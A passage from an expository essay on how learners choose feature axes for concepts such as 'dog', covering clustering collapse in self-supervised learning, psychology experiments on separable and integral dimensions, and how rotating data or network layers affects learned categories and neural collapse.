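But the result depends on Y. If Y is whether the animal needs daily brushing, the poodle will probably end up in a cluster with the Persian cat, and the terrier with the Siamese. The right axes still depend on a purpose, as before, and Y is that purpose written as a variable. If we let Y be everything else we might observe about an animal, we have to say what "everything" includes and how to count it, which brings back the ugly duckling problem.

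The equations also have a solution in which every cluster makes the same prediction, so the clusters don't distinguish between animals. All the divergences for an animal are then equal, so every animal has the same probability of belonging to a given cluster, and the clusters' average predictions stay the same. This is true for any β. To test whether the solution is stable, we can make the two clusters' predictions slightly different. In the barking example, each round multiplies a small difference by β/2. The difference therefore dies out if β, which sets how much we value prediction, is below 2, and grows if β is above 2.

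### Learning features and clusters together

An obvious next step is to let a program adjust its features until they form good clusters. Let φ(x) be the features that a neural network calculates from a picture x. The simplest version would choose φ, the prototypes and the memberships together to minimise

Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ) − μ_c(i)‖²

This has a useless solution. If the network gives every picture the same features, all the points coincide, one prototype fits them perfectly, and the total is zero. Putting everything in one cluster is self-consistent, and no other grouping can score better by this measure. The same formula was a sensible test of a grouping when the features were fixed, because the program couldn't move the points.

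DeepCluster, which Mathilde Caron and colleagues published in 2018, alternates between running k-means on the network's current features and training the network to predict which cluster each picture belongs to. This can also collapse. If all the pictures are in one cluster, the network can be right by always giving the same answer, so its features don't need to distinguish any pictures, and k-means can leave them all in one cluster.

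Caron and colleagues prevented this with two rules. When a cluster becomes empty, the program moves its prototype next to another cluster's and divides that cluster's pictures between the two. During training, it also draws pictures from every cluster equally often, so the network can't do well by predicting only the largest cluster.

Later methods use other constraints. In 2020, Yuki Asano and colleagues required the clusters to be equal in size. SwAV, from the same year, spreads each batch of pictures evenly across the clusters. DINO, from 2021, subtracts a running average from one network's outputs so that no single output can dominate, and sharpens them so that they don't all become equal. Some methods require a network to rebuild the original picture from its features, which it couldn't do if every picture had the same features.

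Equal sizes are a strong assumption. If there are 90 cats and 10 dogs, splitting them into two equal clusters puts at least 40 cats in with the dogs. With ten clusters of ten, one could hold all the dogs, but the cats would be split among the other nine. So requiring equal sizes prevents the collapse, but it doesn't determine how many kinds of animal there are.

Preventing the collapse also doesn't decide which features to use. Suppose the program can choose weights a and b for the two features of the four corners, as long as a² + b² = 1. It can put all the weight on either feature, which drops the other. Each choice makes a different pairing fit perfectly, with a total of zero and clusters of equal size. The two pairings therefore tie, although the left and right pairs were clearly better before the program could choose the weights.

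In practice, the way researchers alter the pictures helps to break such ties. SwAV makes several versions of each picture by cropping it and changing its colours, then trains the network to predict the cluster of one version from another. This teaches the network to ignore the crop and the exact colours. For the four corners, we could decide that changing the second feature from 0 to 2 leaves a thing the same. A and B must then share a cluster, and so must C and D.

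DeepCluster makes a similar decision earlier, by removing the colour from pictures before they reach the network. That is sensible for grouping a black poodle with a white one, but it would be a mistake for sorting ripe fruit from unripe. So even without labels, a person has decided which differences between pictures to ignore.

### Which assumption does the work?

Each of these methods can find axes that nobody specified, but only because of something else that its users supplied.

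| Method | What fixes the axes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Comparable units, perpendicular axes and unequal variances | Signs, and rotation where variances are equal |
| Linear ICA | Linear mixing of independent features, at most one of them Gaussian | Order, sign and scale |
| Nonlinear ICA | Independence, plus time, an observed variable, sparsity or limited bending | Order, and often the scale or bending of each axis |
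| The network of Saxe and colleagues | A list of features and distinctions of unequal strength | Rotation where strengths are equal |
| Information bottleneck | The variable to predict and the value of predicting it | Anything that doesn't help to predict it |
| Joint clustering | Which changes to a picture don't matter, and rules against collapse | The right number and sizes of clusters |

A learner that relies on assumptions about time, sparsity or unequal variances could find features such as fur and barking without knowing anything about dogs. Choosing the axes therefore needn't involve the circularity that the reader of *Natural Latents* feared.

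With no limits on the transformations, a search for independent features has infinitely many answers. Two learners with different built-in assumptions could watch the same animals and explain what they saw equally well using different axes. They would share a concept of dogs only if their assumptions were similar enough or if dogs formed a cluster on both sets of axes.

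## Which axes do people use?

Even if many sets of axes fit the data, people talk about size, colour and shape as if these were the obvious features. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people perceive things along such axes, mostly using coloured squares, tones and striped discs rather than animals.

### One feature at a time, or both at once

The psychologist Wendell Garner distinguished between separable and integral features. Size and brightness are separable, because adults can easily attend to the size of a grey square and ignore its brightness. Saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness are integral, because people tend to treat the colour as a whole and it takes effort to judge one without being influenced by the other. Pitch and loudness are integral too. These labels apply to pairs of features, so a feature can be integral with one feature and separable from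 another. *REFRESH*, which models how people judge similarity, gives the example that hue and vividness are integral with each other but separable from shape.

One test is to show people three squares that vary in brightness and one other feature, and ask for the odd one out. Suppose squares X and Y have the same brightness but differ by 4 steps on the other feature, while X and Z differ by 2.5 steps on both. In the city-block (Manhattan) metric, X is closer to Y (4 steps) than to Z (5 steps). In the Euclidean metric, X is closer to Z (about 3.5 steps) than to Y (still 4). Adults with plenty of time usually pair X with Y if the features are separable, and X with Z if they are integral.

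Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2025), in *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli*, checked this link for eight red squares that varied in saturation and brightness. They asked 24 people to rate how similar each pair was, and a program arranged the squares to make the distances between them match the ratings. The misfit was 0.04 with Euclidean distance and 3.19 with city-block distance.

Rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean distances, so this result suggests that people judge the similarity of colours without relying on particular axes. But the match between kinds of features and metrics may be only approximate. For separable pairs, the *REFRESH* model predicts that similarity follows Euclidean distance among very similar things and city-block distance among moderately similar ones.

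### Turning the boundary by 45 degrees

We can also test for axes by teaching people the same two categories in two orientations. Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, review experiments with striped discs that vary in the width and tilt of their stripes. In one version, the boundary between the categories runs along an axis, so width alone determines the answer. In the other, the categories and the boundary between them are rotated by 45 degrees, so the learner has to combine width and tilt. Learners see one disc at a time, choose category A or B, and find out whether they were right.

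The two versions have the same Euclidean distances within and between categories, so a learner who used only those distances would find them equally hard. But people learn the version with the boundary along an axis much better.

Selective attention could explain the difference. Suppose two discs in category A are at (45, 20) and (45, 80), and a disc in category B is at (55, 20). The A discs are 60 apart, while the first is 10 from the B disc. If we give the second axis a weight of zero, the A discs coincide and the B disc is still 10 away. After the rotation, the A discs differ by 42.4 on each axis, and the first A disc differs from the B disc by 7.1 on each, so however we weight the axes, the A discs remain six times as far from each other as the first is from the B disc.

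Macaques show the same advantage. In the first 600 trials of their second task, they were 90% correct when the boundary ran along an axis and 67% correct when it was diagonal. They have no words for "wide" or "narrow", so the advantage doesn't depend on language. Pigeons, tested with eight birds on each version, learned both equally well, and *Mechanisms of object recognition* reports that rats show no difference either.

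People and macaques also seem to learn something different in the two versions. Smith and colleagues trained them on discs from one part of the space, then switched to discs from another part. Both species continued almost without error if the boundary lay along an axis, but made more errors if it was diagonal. In a stricter test, people got feedback only at the end of each block. They applied the single-feature rule to new discs but couldn't transfer the diagonal category at all.

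According to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, people learn rule-like categories better when related examples come in blocks (by about 0.47 standard deviations), and rotated categories better when the examples are mixed (by about 0.33 standard deviations).

These experiments are good evidence that people have preferred axes for some features, but they don't show that people need those axes to learn "dog". Smith and colleagues suggest that many natural categories resemble the diagonal version, but with many more features. Barking, size or fur alone won't separate dogs from other animals; a basenji, for example, hardly barks. If Smith and colleagues are right, people may learn "dog" much as a pigeon would, by responding to the whole animal.

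### Do colours have preferred axes?

Foard and Kemler found in 1984 that people sort colours more easily by saturation or brightness than by axes halfway between the two. If people perceived integral features only as wholes, rotating the axes should make no difference. Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988), in *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, found something similar for sounds. Variation in an irrelevant feature interfered least when the features were pitch and loudness, and more when they were volume and brightness, another way to describe the same sounds. Grau and Kemler Nelson concluded that a feature can be psychologically real even if people sometimes process it as part of a whole.

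Robert Melara and colleagues saw such preferred axes as a challenge to the idea that people perceive integral features as wholes. Kemler Nelson replied in *Processing Integral Dimensions* (1993) that they had interpreted the evidence too narrowly. She held that people perceive a colour or tone as a whole and only occasionally analyse it into features.

The disagreement is partly about timing. With less time, people should use single features less often if they start with a whole and need effort to take it apart, but more often if they start with separate features and quickly combine them. Edmunds and colleagues tested this by showing students three coloured squares for either a tenth of a second or two seconds and asking which was the odd one out. They checked whether each block of eight answers best fitted a single feature, overall similarity or an exact match on either feature.

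Single features best explained students' responses in 11.9% of blocks after the short display and 1.8% after the long one. An earlier analysis, which assigned each student one strategy for the whole experiment, had shown no clear effect, so Edmunds and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 new students and found 14.2% and 1.2%. These results support the idea that people combine features that were separate at first. But the effect is small, both experiments came from the same laboratory, and even after the short display, people used overall similarity in about 85% of blocks.

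People may therefore have preferred axes and still judge similarity in a nearly Euclidean way. The brain may register saturation and brightness separately, then combine them before most judgements. But some integral spaces have no obvious axes. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* describes faces made by blending photographs of four people. The faces vary along two axes, each running from one person to another, but neither axis is something people would normally name.

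### Learning a new axis

Artificial faces are useful for testing whether people can acquire an axis. In 1998, Philippe Schyns, Robert Goldstone and Jean-Pierre Thibaut argued that people create new features when they need them to tell categories apart, instead of always choosing from a fixed list. Goldstone and Mark Steyvers tested a related idea in 2001 with blended faces and with colours. They arranged 16 faces or colours in a circle in feature space and taught people to divide it with a straight boundary. They then taught them a new boundary, rotated either 90 or 45 degrees from the old one.

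They did better with the 90-degree boundary, although it was further from the one they had learned. Goldstone and Steyvers concluded that people had learned two axes, the one they needed for the categories and another for the variation they could ignore. The new boundary at 90 degrees depended only on that second axis. (A 2003 paper on shapes by Hans Op de Beeck and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion, that category learning can bias dimensions but not separate them.)

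When colours are arranged in a circle, the axis perpendicular to the learned one is also uncorrelated with it, so the experiment couldn't show which property people had used. In *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, Jones and Goldstone separated perpendicularity from lack of correlation by arranging 24 colours in an ellipse, where the uncorrelated axis was only 60 degrees from the learned one. People averaged 81.3% correct on a new task that used the perpendicular axis and 74.6% on one that used the uncorrelated axis. With blended faces, the figures were 79.8% and 76.1%, though only 20 students took part.

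The students chose a second axis perpendicular to the first even when the two were correlated, whereas independent component analysis, a method for finding axes in data, would choose uncorrelated features. Perpendicular directions require a metric, so people apparently had a sense of distance between the faces before they learned any axes for them.

If people knew only which colours were close neighbours, their colour space would be like a rubber sheet, as Jones and Goldstone describe it. We could stretch it without changing anything people perceived, so no two directions would have a definite angle between them. Their results suggest instead that the distances and angles are fixed, but that the space has no preferred axes until people learn a category.

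A further experiment found that people also pick up the direction in which the training faces vary most, even when it has nothing to do with the categories. This resembles principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in data. Depending on which direction the training faces varied in most, people later tilted a new boundary by an average of 11 degrees one way or 14 degrees the other.

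Such training may change only where people expect boundaries to lie, not how they perceive the faces. Jones and Goldstone link this possibility to work by Joseph Austerweil and Thomas Griffiths in 2010. Suppose a learner starts out undecided about whether boundaries always run along one of two perpendicular axes or are equally likely to run along either axis or either diagonal. Three boundaries in a row along the axes would be eight times as likely in the first case, so the learner would then strongly expect the next boundary to follow an axis too.

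The axes people use come partly from the categories they have learned. A person who has learned to tell dogs from cats may pay more attention to muzzles and then use them to classify other animals. This makes the explanation circular in another way, because concepts depend on axes and axes depend on concepts. But the explanation still has content, since the metric limits which axes people can learn.

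### Conceptual spaces

Peter Gärdenfors built a general theory of concepts on this kind of geometry. He groups features into domains, which are sets of features that are integral with one another and separable from all others. Hue, saturation and brightness form the domain of colour. A natural property, such as green, is a convex region of one domain, so if two colours are green, every colour on the straight line between them is green too. A concept such as "apple" covers a region in several domains, including colour, taste, size and shape. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors add that features in different domains can be correlated, as ripeness, colour and taste are in fruit.

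Prototypes produce convex regions automatically if the metric is Euclidean. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q if ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖². When we multiply out both sides, the squared terms in x cancel, which leaves

2(q − p) · x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

The dot means we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. With two features, the formula describes everything on one side of a straight line. Each concept is the overlap of such areas, one for each rival prototype, and it is convex because the areas are convex.

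The proof fails for the city-block metric. Suppose the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 2). The points (0.8, 3) and (2.8, 0) are both closer to the first prototype, but the point halfway between them, (1.8, 1.5), is closer to the second, at a distance of 2.7 rather than 3.3. This matters for words like "dog", which cover several domains. Features from different domains are separable by definition, and the city-block metric tends to fit separable features better.

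A more basic objection is that the theory presupposes its axes. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, describes the usual way to build a conceptual space. Researchers ask people how similar various things are, place them so that the distances between them match the answers, and choose the number of dimensions that fits best. The resulting axes have no interpretation at first. With colours, researchers can recognise hue, saturation and brightness. But if the metric is Euclidean, any rotation of the axes fits the answers equally well, so the answers don't determine which axes to use.

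Bending the axes would change which regions are convex, but rotating them wouldn't, because straight lines remain straight. Someone who began with "grue" and "bleen" would draw different straight lines from someone who began with "green" and "blue", so different properties would count as natural. Gärdenfors can reply that many of our axes come from the senses, and that people keep the ones that help them survive and communicate. He regards conceptual spaces as tools for explaining and predicting behaviour, and avoids the question of how real they are. His reply works well for colour and temperature, but less well for features no sense supplies directly, such as whether an animal is tame.

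Scholz distinguishes two meanings of "natural." A natural concept may be economical for a mind with limited memory, or it may reflect an objective division in the world. Convex regions are good evidence of economy, but we would need other evidence, such as the dog and wolf genomes, to show that a region also reflects an objective division.

### Do theories choose the features?

In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity can't hold a concept together, because we first need to know which similarities matter. They held that people use background theories to decide this. For example, gills, fins and a streamlined body are important to the concept "fish" because people understand how they help a fish live and swim underwater. In another example, a man at a party jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Hardly anyone would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk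 people, but people may well conclude that he is drunk because that would explain what he did.

A theory has a clear advantage over similarity alone because it can supply both a list of features and reasons to give some of them more weight. It could also explain why people who learn that a whale breathes air and suckles its young stop calling it a fish, even though it looks like one.

Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors raise three difficulties with explaining concepts by theories. A theory consists of statements, which consist of concepts, so the explanation risks being circular. Psychologists also haven't explained where the theories come from. And since several theories can fit the same observations, we would still need to explain why people have the one they do.

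Circularity is the least serious of these difficulties, since a child could improve concepts and theories together, just as they could improve concepts and goals together. But we would need a definite rule for how theories and concepts revise each other to know whether this process settles on one answer. The third difficulty repeats the problem of the axes, since we would have to choose among theories instead of features.

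Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors suggest that a concept holds together to the extent that its features vary together, as beak shape and feeding habits do among birds. They measure this with principal components. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, one component captures 95% of the variation, compared with 50% if they are uncorrelated. The calculation needs no theory of birds, but somebody still has to list the features and choose their units, which is the task Murphy and Medin wanted theories to perform.

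The members of a category invented for an occasion, such as "things to save from a fire", may have almost nothing in common except a purpose, so people can form categories without relying on overall similarity. But people find such categories less coherent and harder to remember than natural ones like "cat", which is some evidence that overall similarity matters too.

The two accounts may describe different concepts. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) distinguishes concepts by what they must fit, which may be the world as experts study it, the way a community uses its words, or one person's own experience. Experts classify whales and bats as mammals even though they look little alike, so theory matters for expert concepts. Similarity is often enough for people learning from experience. In a 1968 experiment that Hampton describes, people learned to sort random patterns of nine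 dots into groups based on two prototypes. They could later easily classify the prototypes themselves, which they had never seen, although they had no theory of dot patterns to guide them. A child's concept of "dog" probably relies more on similarity at first, while a biologist's relies more on theory.

### The odd one out among everyday objects

Most of these experiments use two features that researchers chose in advance. Martin Hebart and colleagues instead tried to recover the features from people's judgements. In a 2020 study, they showed people photographs of three objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. A dog goes with a cat when the third object is a hammer, but may go with a wolf when the third is a cat. Because the third object changes which similarities matter, many such judgements can reveal many features.

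Their model gives each object i a list of numbers, xᵢ. It multiplies the matching numbers of two objects and adds the results to get their similarity, xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that people will pair i with j and reject k is

exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

For example, if a dog and a cat are both at (2, 0) and a hammer is at (0, 2), the dog and cat have a similarity of 4 and the other pairs have 0. The model then predicts that people will reject the hammer about 96% of the time.

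Rotating the axes wouldn't change any of these similarities, so the choices can't fix the axes by themselves. Hebart and colleagues fixed them by requiring that the numbers not be negative and by penalizing their total size, which pushes most of them towards zero. The result is sparse, meaning that each object has only a few features to any noticeable degree.

If we rotate the example by 45 degrees, the dog and cat move to (1.41, 1.41) and the hammer to (−1.41, 1.41). The predictions stay the same, but one of the hammer's numbers is now negative, and the total size of the numbers rises from 6 to about 8.5. The program therefore selects the original axes, with one for animals and one for tools.

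The full model had 49 dimensions and explained most of the variation in people's choices that any model could have explained. The dimensions were highly reproducible, and many were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or made of metal. When people rated objects directly on these dimensions, their ratings matched the model well. This match is the best evidence that the axes mean something to people, because nothing in the program required the axes to be easy to understand.

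The constraints still rest on the assumption that an object either lacks a feature or has it to some degree, and that most objects lack most features. This is reasonable for "made of metal" but awkward for size, since every object has a size. The result also depends on which objects the researchers include. If every object were at (2, 2), with equal amounts of both features, the same rotation would move them all to (0, 2.83). The total for each object would fall from 4 to 2.83 without any negative numbers, so the program would choose a single axis that mixed the two features.

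## What happens to a network's categories when its axes are rotated?

In the odd-one-out experiment, people's choices left the axes free to rotate until Hebart and colleagues added constraints. We can also ask whether a neural network's axes are free to rotate. Each layer of a network encodes an input as a list of numbers, one per unit. The layer is a feature space whose axes are its units, and a picture of a dog is a point in that space. Rotating the axes preserves Euclidean distances, and so preserves the k-means clusters. But a network does more than measure distances, so a rotation could still affect how it learns categories or what its units respond to.

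Researchers have rotated data before training a program on it, rotated a layer of a trained network, and compared the units of trained networks with random mixtures of units. These experiments test different things, and a rotation that is harmless in one can do a lot of damage in another.

### Rotating the data before training

Suppose we train a program on animals described by weight, muzzle length and barks, then rotate the axes and train it again from scratch. If it gives every new animal, described in the rotated axes, the same label as before, the learning method is rotation-invariant. Ng (2004) proved in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that such methods can need many more training examples when most features are irrelevant.

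For any rotation-invariant method, there is a problem with n features where a threshold on one feature determines the label, but the number of examples the method needs grows at least in proportion to n. With a good feature-selection method, the number grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from 100 features to 10,000 about doubles the number of examples needed with feature selection, but may multiply it by 100 for the rotation-invariant method.

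A small change can make a method lose its rotation invariance. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. To keep the weights small, we can penalise either the sum of their squares (L2) or the sum of their absolute values (L1). L1 tends to produce rules that use few of the original features, much as the penalty on total size picked out axes in the model of Hebart and colleagues. L2 doesn't favour the original axes, because rotating them leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

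Ng compared the two penalties using 100 training examples and up to 1,000 features, only one of which mattered. The error stayed low with L1, but with L2 it quickly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Many neural networks are also rotation-invariant. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) explains that this holds if every unit in the first layer connects to every feature, the random starting weights favour no direction, and ordinary gradient descent adjusts the weights. The first layer uses only weighted sums of the inputs. If we rotate the inputs, training rotates the weights in the same way, so the sums don't change.

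According to Warmuth and colleagues, the earlier limits mattered only when there were fewer examples than features. They proved that noise makes the problem last longer. A rotation-invariant method does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it can't be especially good at the versions in which one feature matters. In their example, the label is the first of d features plus noise with variance σ², and there are m examples per feature. The method's average error is then at least

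[(d − 1)/d] × σ²/(σ² + m)

where always guessing zero would give an error of 1. With 1,000 features and noise as strong as the signal, the error is at least 0.50 after 1,000 examples and still at least 0.10 after 9,000.

Warmuth and colleagues also tested networks on small pictures of clothing. A standard network and a modified one both reached 85% accuracy. When they doubled the number of features by adding random pixels, the modified network stayed at 85%, but the standard one fell to 71% and gave the random pixels almost as much weight as the real ones.

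The modified network replaces each first-layer weight with a product of two numbers, u and v, and trains both. For the same error signal, the product changes at a rate proportional to u² + v². A weight with u = v = 1 therefore changes 100 times as fast as one with u = v = 0.1, so weights that have started to be useful grow quickly while the others stay small. This breaks the rotation invariance, because training now depends on which feature each weight belongs to.

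The kind of label also affects how well a rotation-invariant method learns. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied logistic regression with more examples than features, where only s of the d features matter. If each label is an exact probability, such as "80% dog", a rotation-invariant method can recover the right weights. If each label is only "dog" or "not dog", drawn at random with that probability, the method's excess error after n examples is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n. A simple method that isn't rotation-invariant can reduce the error to order (s log d)/n. With 1,000 features of which one matters, these rates are 999/n and 6.9/n, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes Gaussian features with no preferred direction, which real animals don't have, but people do usually label animals "dog"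 or "not dog" when they point at them.

### Rotated tables

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) looked for the effect in real data by comparing neural networks with programs built from decision trees. They used 45 tables, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main comparison. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, for example whether an animal weighs more than 10 kg. The tree programs did better on the original columns.

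The researchers then randomly rotated the tables with only numerical features (they list 15 for classification). This reversed the ranking, and the networks beat the trees. Only the ResNets, a fairly standard type of network, kept their accuracy. A boundary that ran along one axis becomes diagonal after a rotation, so a tree can follow it only with a staircase of many small splits. People and macaques had the same kind of difficulty with the striped discs.

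Rotation lowered accuracy less when Grinsztajn and colleagues first removed the least important half of the features. Irrelevant features made the loss worse because a program can no longer drop them one by one once rotation has spread them over every axis.

These results are good evidence that the original columns carry information about the labels. However, people chose those columns, and people tend to record attributes, such as age and weight, that they expect to matter. We can't tell from the experiment whether axes that nobody had selected would be as useful.

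Later results are mostly consistent with this. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced a network that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the missing labels without further training. Rotation hurt this network less than tree programs, which it hurt badly, but the network still did better on the original axes. *Back To The Roots* (2023) predicts the same pattern for particle physics data, where the original axes have a physical meaning.

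Such networks can even be sensitive to the order of the columns. Reordering columns, like rotation, preserves all distances, yet *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that it could change accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. Removing the parts of the networks that encode column order eliminated the variation without reducing accuracy, so the sensitivity came from how the networks were built rather than from the data.

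### When a rotation helps

In *RoFE*, Qiao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a case where rotating the data improves the results. They classified pictures using a few labelled examples. One network turned each picture into at least 768 numbers, principal component analysis (PCA) reduced these to at most 256, and a second network, designed for tables, predicted the label. The table network first divides each column by its standard deviation.

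The variance of each PCA column shows how much its direction matters, and dividing the column by its standard deviation erases that information. If there are n labelled examples and PCA keeps all n − 1 directions, every pair of examples is √(2n) apart, whatever the pictures show. With 50 examples, that distance is 10. We saw earlier that every possible grouping is self-consistent when all points are equally far apart, so we would learn nothing from clustering these examples.

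Qiao and colleagues fixed this by randomly rotating the PCA axes before the table network divides the columns. In the four-corner example, dividing the original axes by their standard deviations makes the two groupings tie. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, both axes have the same variance, 1.625, so the division shrinks the whole rectangle evenly and the left and right pairs are still the tighter clusters.

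The table gives average scores on 24 image tasks, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Labelled examples per class | PCA axes | Rotated PCA axes | Simple linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| 50 | 75.2 | 77.9 | 76.3 |
| 500 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 |
| All available | 84.3 | 84.3 | 81.9 |

The benefit disappears when labels are plentiful. Qiao and colleagues rotate only the numbers that describe the pictures and leave any ordinary columns alone, which fits what Grinsztajn and colleagues found. In both cases, rotation matters because some later step treats the axes one at a time.

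### Rotating a trained layer

Suppose instead that the network has finished learning, and we rotate one of its layers. Let h be the layer's list of numbers, R the rotation and W the table of weights that leads to the next layer. We replace h with Rh and W with WRᵀ. Because RᵀR leaves every point where it was,

WRᵀ(Rh) = Wh

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the network's answers can't change.

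Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change its categories, because the prototypes rotate with the points and every distance stays the same. A linear read-out, which is a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, gives the same output if we rotate its weights along with the layer, since (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h for any rotation R, weights w and layer values h.

*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews research on brains and networks that uses this kind of geometry. The responses to dogs of every breed and size, seen from every angle, form one region of the space, and the responses to cats form another. Researchers study whether a flat boundary can separate the two regions, which depends on how large they are and how many dimensions they spread over. The regions can be separable even if no unit responds specifically to dogs.

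The argument works only if the next step is linear. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which the ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No simple change to the next layer's weights will generally correct this difference.

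The ReLU does allow us to reorder the units, or to multiply a unit's output by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The second change stretches an axis, which can alter clusters. Suppose the four corners are the outputs of two ReLU units for four pictures. If we double the second unit's output and halve its outgoing weights, the network gives the same answers, but the lower and upper pairs replace the left and right pairs as the tightest clusters. So even when the units are fixed, the network's answers may not determine which points count as close.

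### Stretching the last layer

The problem is worse at the output. Many classifiers and language models end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If wⱼ is the list of weights for answer j, then

p(j) = exp(wⱼ · h) / Σₘ exp(wₘ · h)

Let T be any invertible matrix. If we replace h with Th and every wⱼ with (Tᵀ)⁻¹wⱼ, all the scores stay the same. For example, h = (3, 2) and wⱼ = (1, 2) give a score of 7. If we double the second number of h and halve the second number of wⱼ, we get (3, 4) and (1, 1), which also give 7.

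T can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, so we can't determine from the network's predictions which Euclidean distances are the right ones. If a ReLU produces the last layer, the network can absorb only the reorderings and stretches described above, but we can still use any T to describe the layer. Penalising the squares of the weights during training favours some stretched versions over others, but it doesn't favour any rotation over another.

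In 2023, Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a way to choose a geometry for language models. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They look for a measure of angle that makes such concepts perpendicular, and estimate it from the covariance matrix C of the output weights for all the words and word pieces in the model's vocabulary. The squared distance between two of these lists of weights is then

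(wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (wᵢ − wⱼ)

Any change of axes that transforms the weights also transforms C, and the two effects cancel, as they did for Gaussian mixtures with full covariance. The distances therefore no longer depend on which equivalent version of the network we got.

C depends on the vocabulary, so a model with thousands more breed names in its vocabulary would have a different C and possibly different clusters. The method also needs a judgement about which concepts can vary independently, so it replaces the choice of axes with an assumption about meaning. That assumption may be easier to defend, because we can test it on pairs of concepts that weren't used to choose the measure.

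### Any reversible change

We could go further and allow any smooth, reversible change to a layer, as long as the next step undoes it. The network would still give the same answers, but the layer would keep very little of its geometry.

Rotating the axes does not change which inputs lead to the same output. If a network gives one answer for four of the seven animals in the first table and another for the remaining three, no relabelling of its layers can turn that into five and two. The number of dimensions in any bottleneck between layers also stays the same. So does the overall shape of the set of inputs that share an output, such as whether it is in one piece or two.

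Sparsity, by contrast, loses its meaning if we allow any change of axes, because we can always choose axes that make a step look simple. To make it meaningful, we would need a reason to allow fewer changes. The input might provide one, since pixels in a picture have neighbours and words in a sentence have an order, and many networks preserve some of that arrangement from layer to layer. The starting weights or the training method might provide another.

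| Property of a layer | Rotation | Any invertible linear change | Any smooth reversible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs lead to the same output | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Whether a flat boundary separates dogs from cats | Survives | Survives | Can change |
| Distances and nearest-prototype clusters | Survive | Can change | Can change |
| What each axis responds to | Can change | Can change | Can change |
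| How few axes a read-out needs | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Someone who claims that a network has "found the dog cluster" may mean any of the first three rows. The claim that the network sorts dogs from other animals remains true under every change, but saying that its representations of dogs lie close together requires a metric, which the network's answers don't provide.

### Features that gather at class means

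Training may still lead to a particular geometry, even if others would give the same answers. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on the training pictures. The last-layer activations for each class moved closer to their class mean, and the means became closer to equally spaced. The output weights lined up with the means, and the networks came to choose the class with the nearest mean. The researchers called this neural collapse and observed it in three types of network on seven data sets.

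The softmax picks the class with the nearest mean when its weights line up with the class means. We measure everything from the average of the class means and write μⱼ for the mean of class j. When we compare a point h's squared distances to the means, the point's own squared length cancels, as it did with the two prototypes earlier. The squared lengths of the means also cancel, because the means are equally long. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest μⱼ · h, and the softmax compares these same products.

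Suppose the means for dogs, cats and wolves are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and a new animal is at (0.6, −0.5). Its dot products with the means are 0.60, −0.73 and 0.13, and its squared distances from them are 0.41, 3.08 and 1.34. The dog mean has both the largest dot product and the smallest distance, so the animal is classified as a dog under either rule.

This is the account of concepts we started with, in which a dog is whatever is closest to the average dog. Rotating the axes doesn't change which class average a picture is closest to. If the collapse is complete, each training picture sits exactly on its class mean, so it stays closest to that mean under any invertible change. New pictures don't land exactly on the means, so stretching the space could still move them closer to the mean of a different class.

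But these categories came from the labels rather than the network. If we trained the network to separate big dogs from small ones and it learned to do so without mistakes, we would expect it to form those two clusters instead.

Collapse can also erase the category "dog". Suppose the labels are "poodle", "terrier", "Siamese cat" and "teapot". When the class means are equally far apart, the poodle mean is as far from the terrier mean as it is from the teapot mean. Any grouping of the four means is then self-consistent, as in the ugly duckling theorem, so the last layer provides no basis for grouping the two dogs together. Training approaches this state but may not reach it, and earlier layers may keep the similarities that the last one loses.

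### What single units respond to

Rotation changes what each axis responds to, but that matters only if the original units meant something. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues selected the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random directions that mixed all the units. In both cases the pictures had something recognisable in common. The researchers concluded that meaning belongs to the space as a whole rather than to individual units.

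Tight clusters could produce that result whatever the axes mean. In a fully collapsed layer, all pictures of a class are at the same point, so they score the same in any direction. The highest-scoring pictures in a random direction would therefore almost always belong to a single class. Finding a common theme among them is evidence of clusters, but it is weak evidence about whether some axes are better than others.

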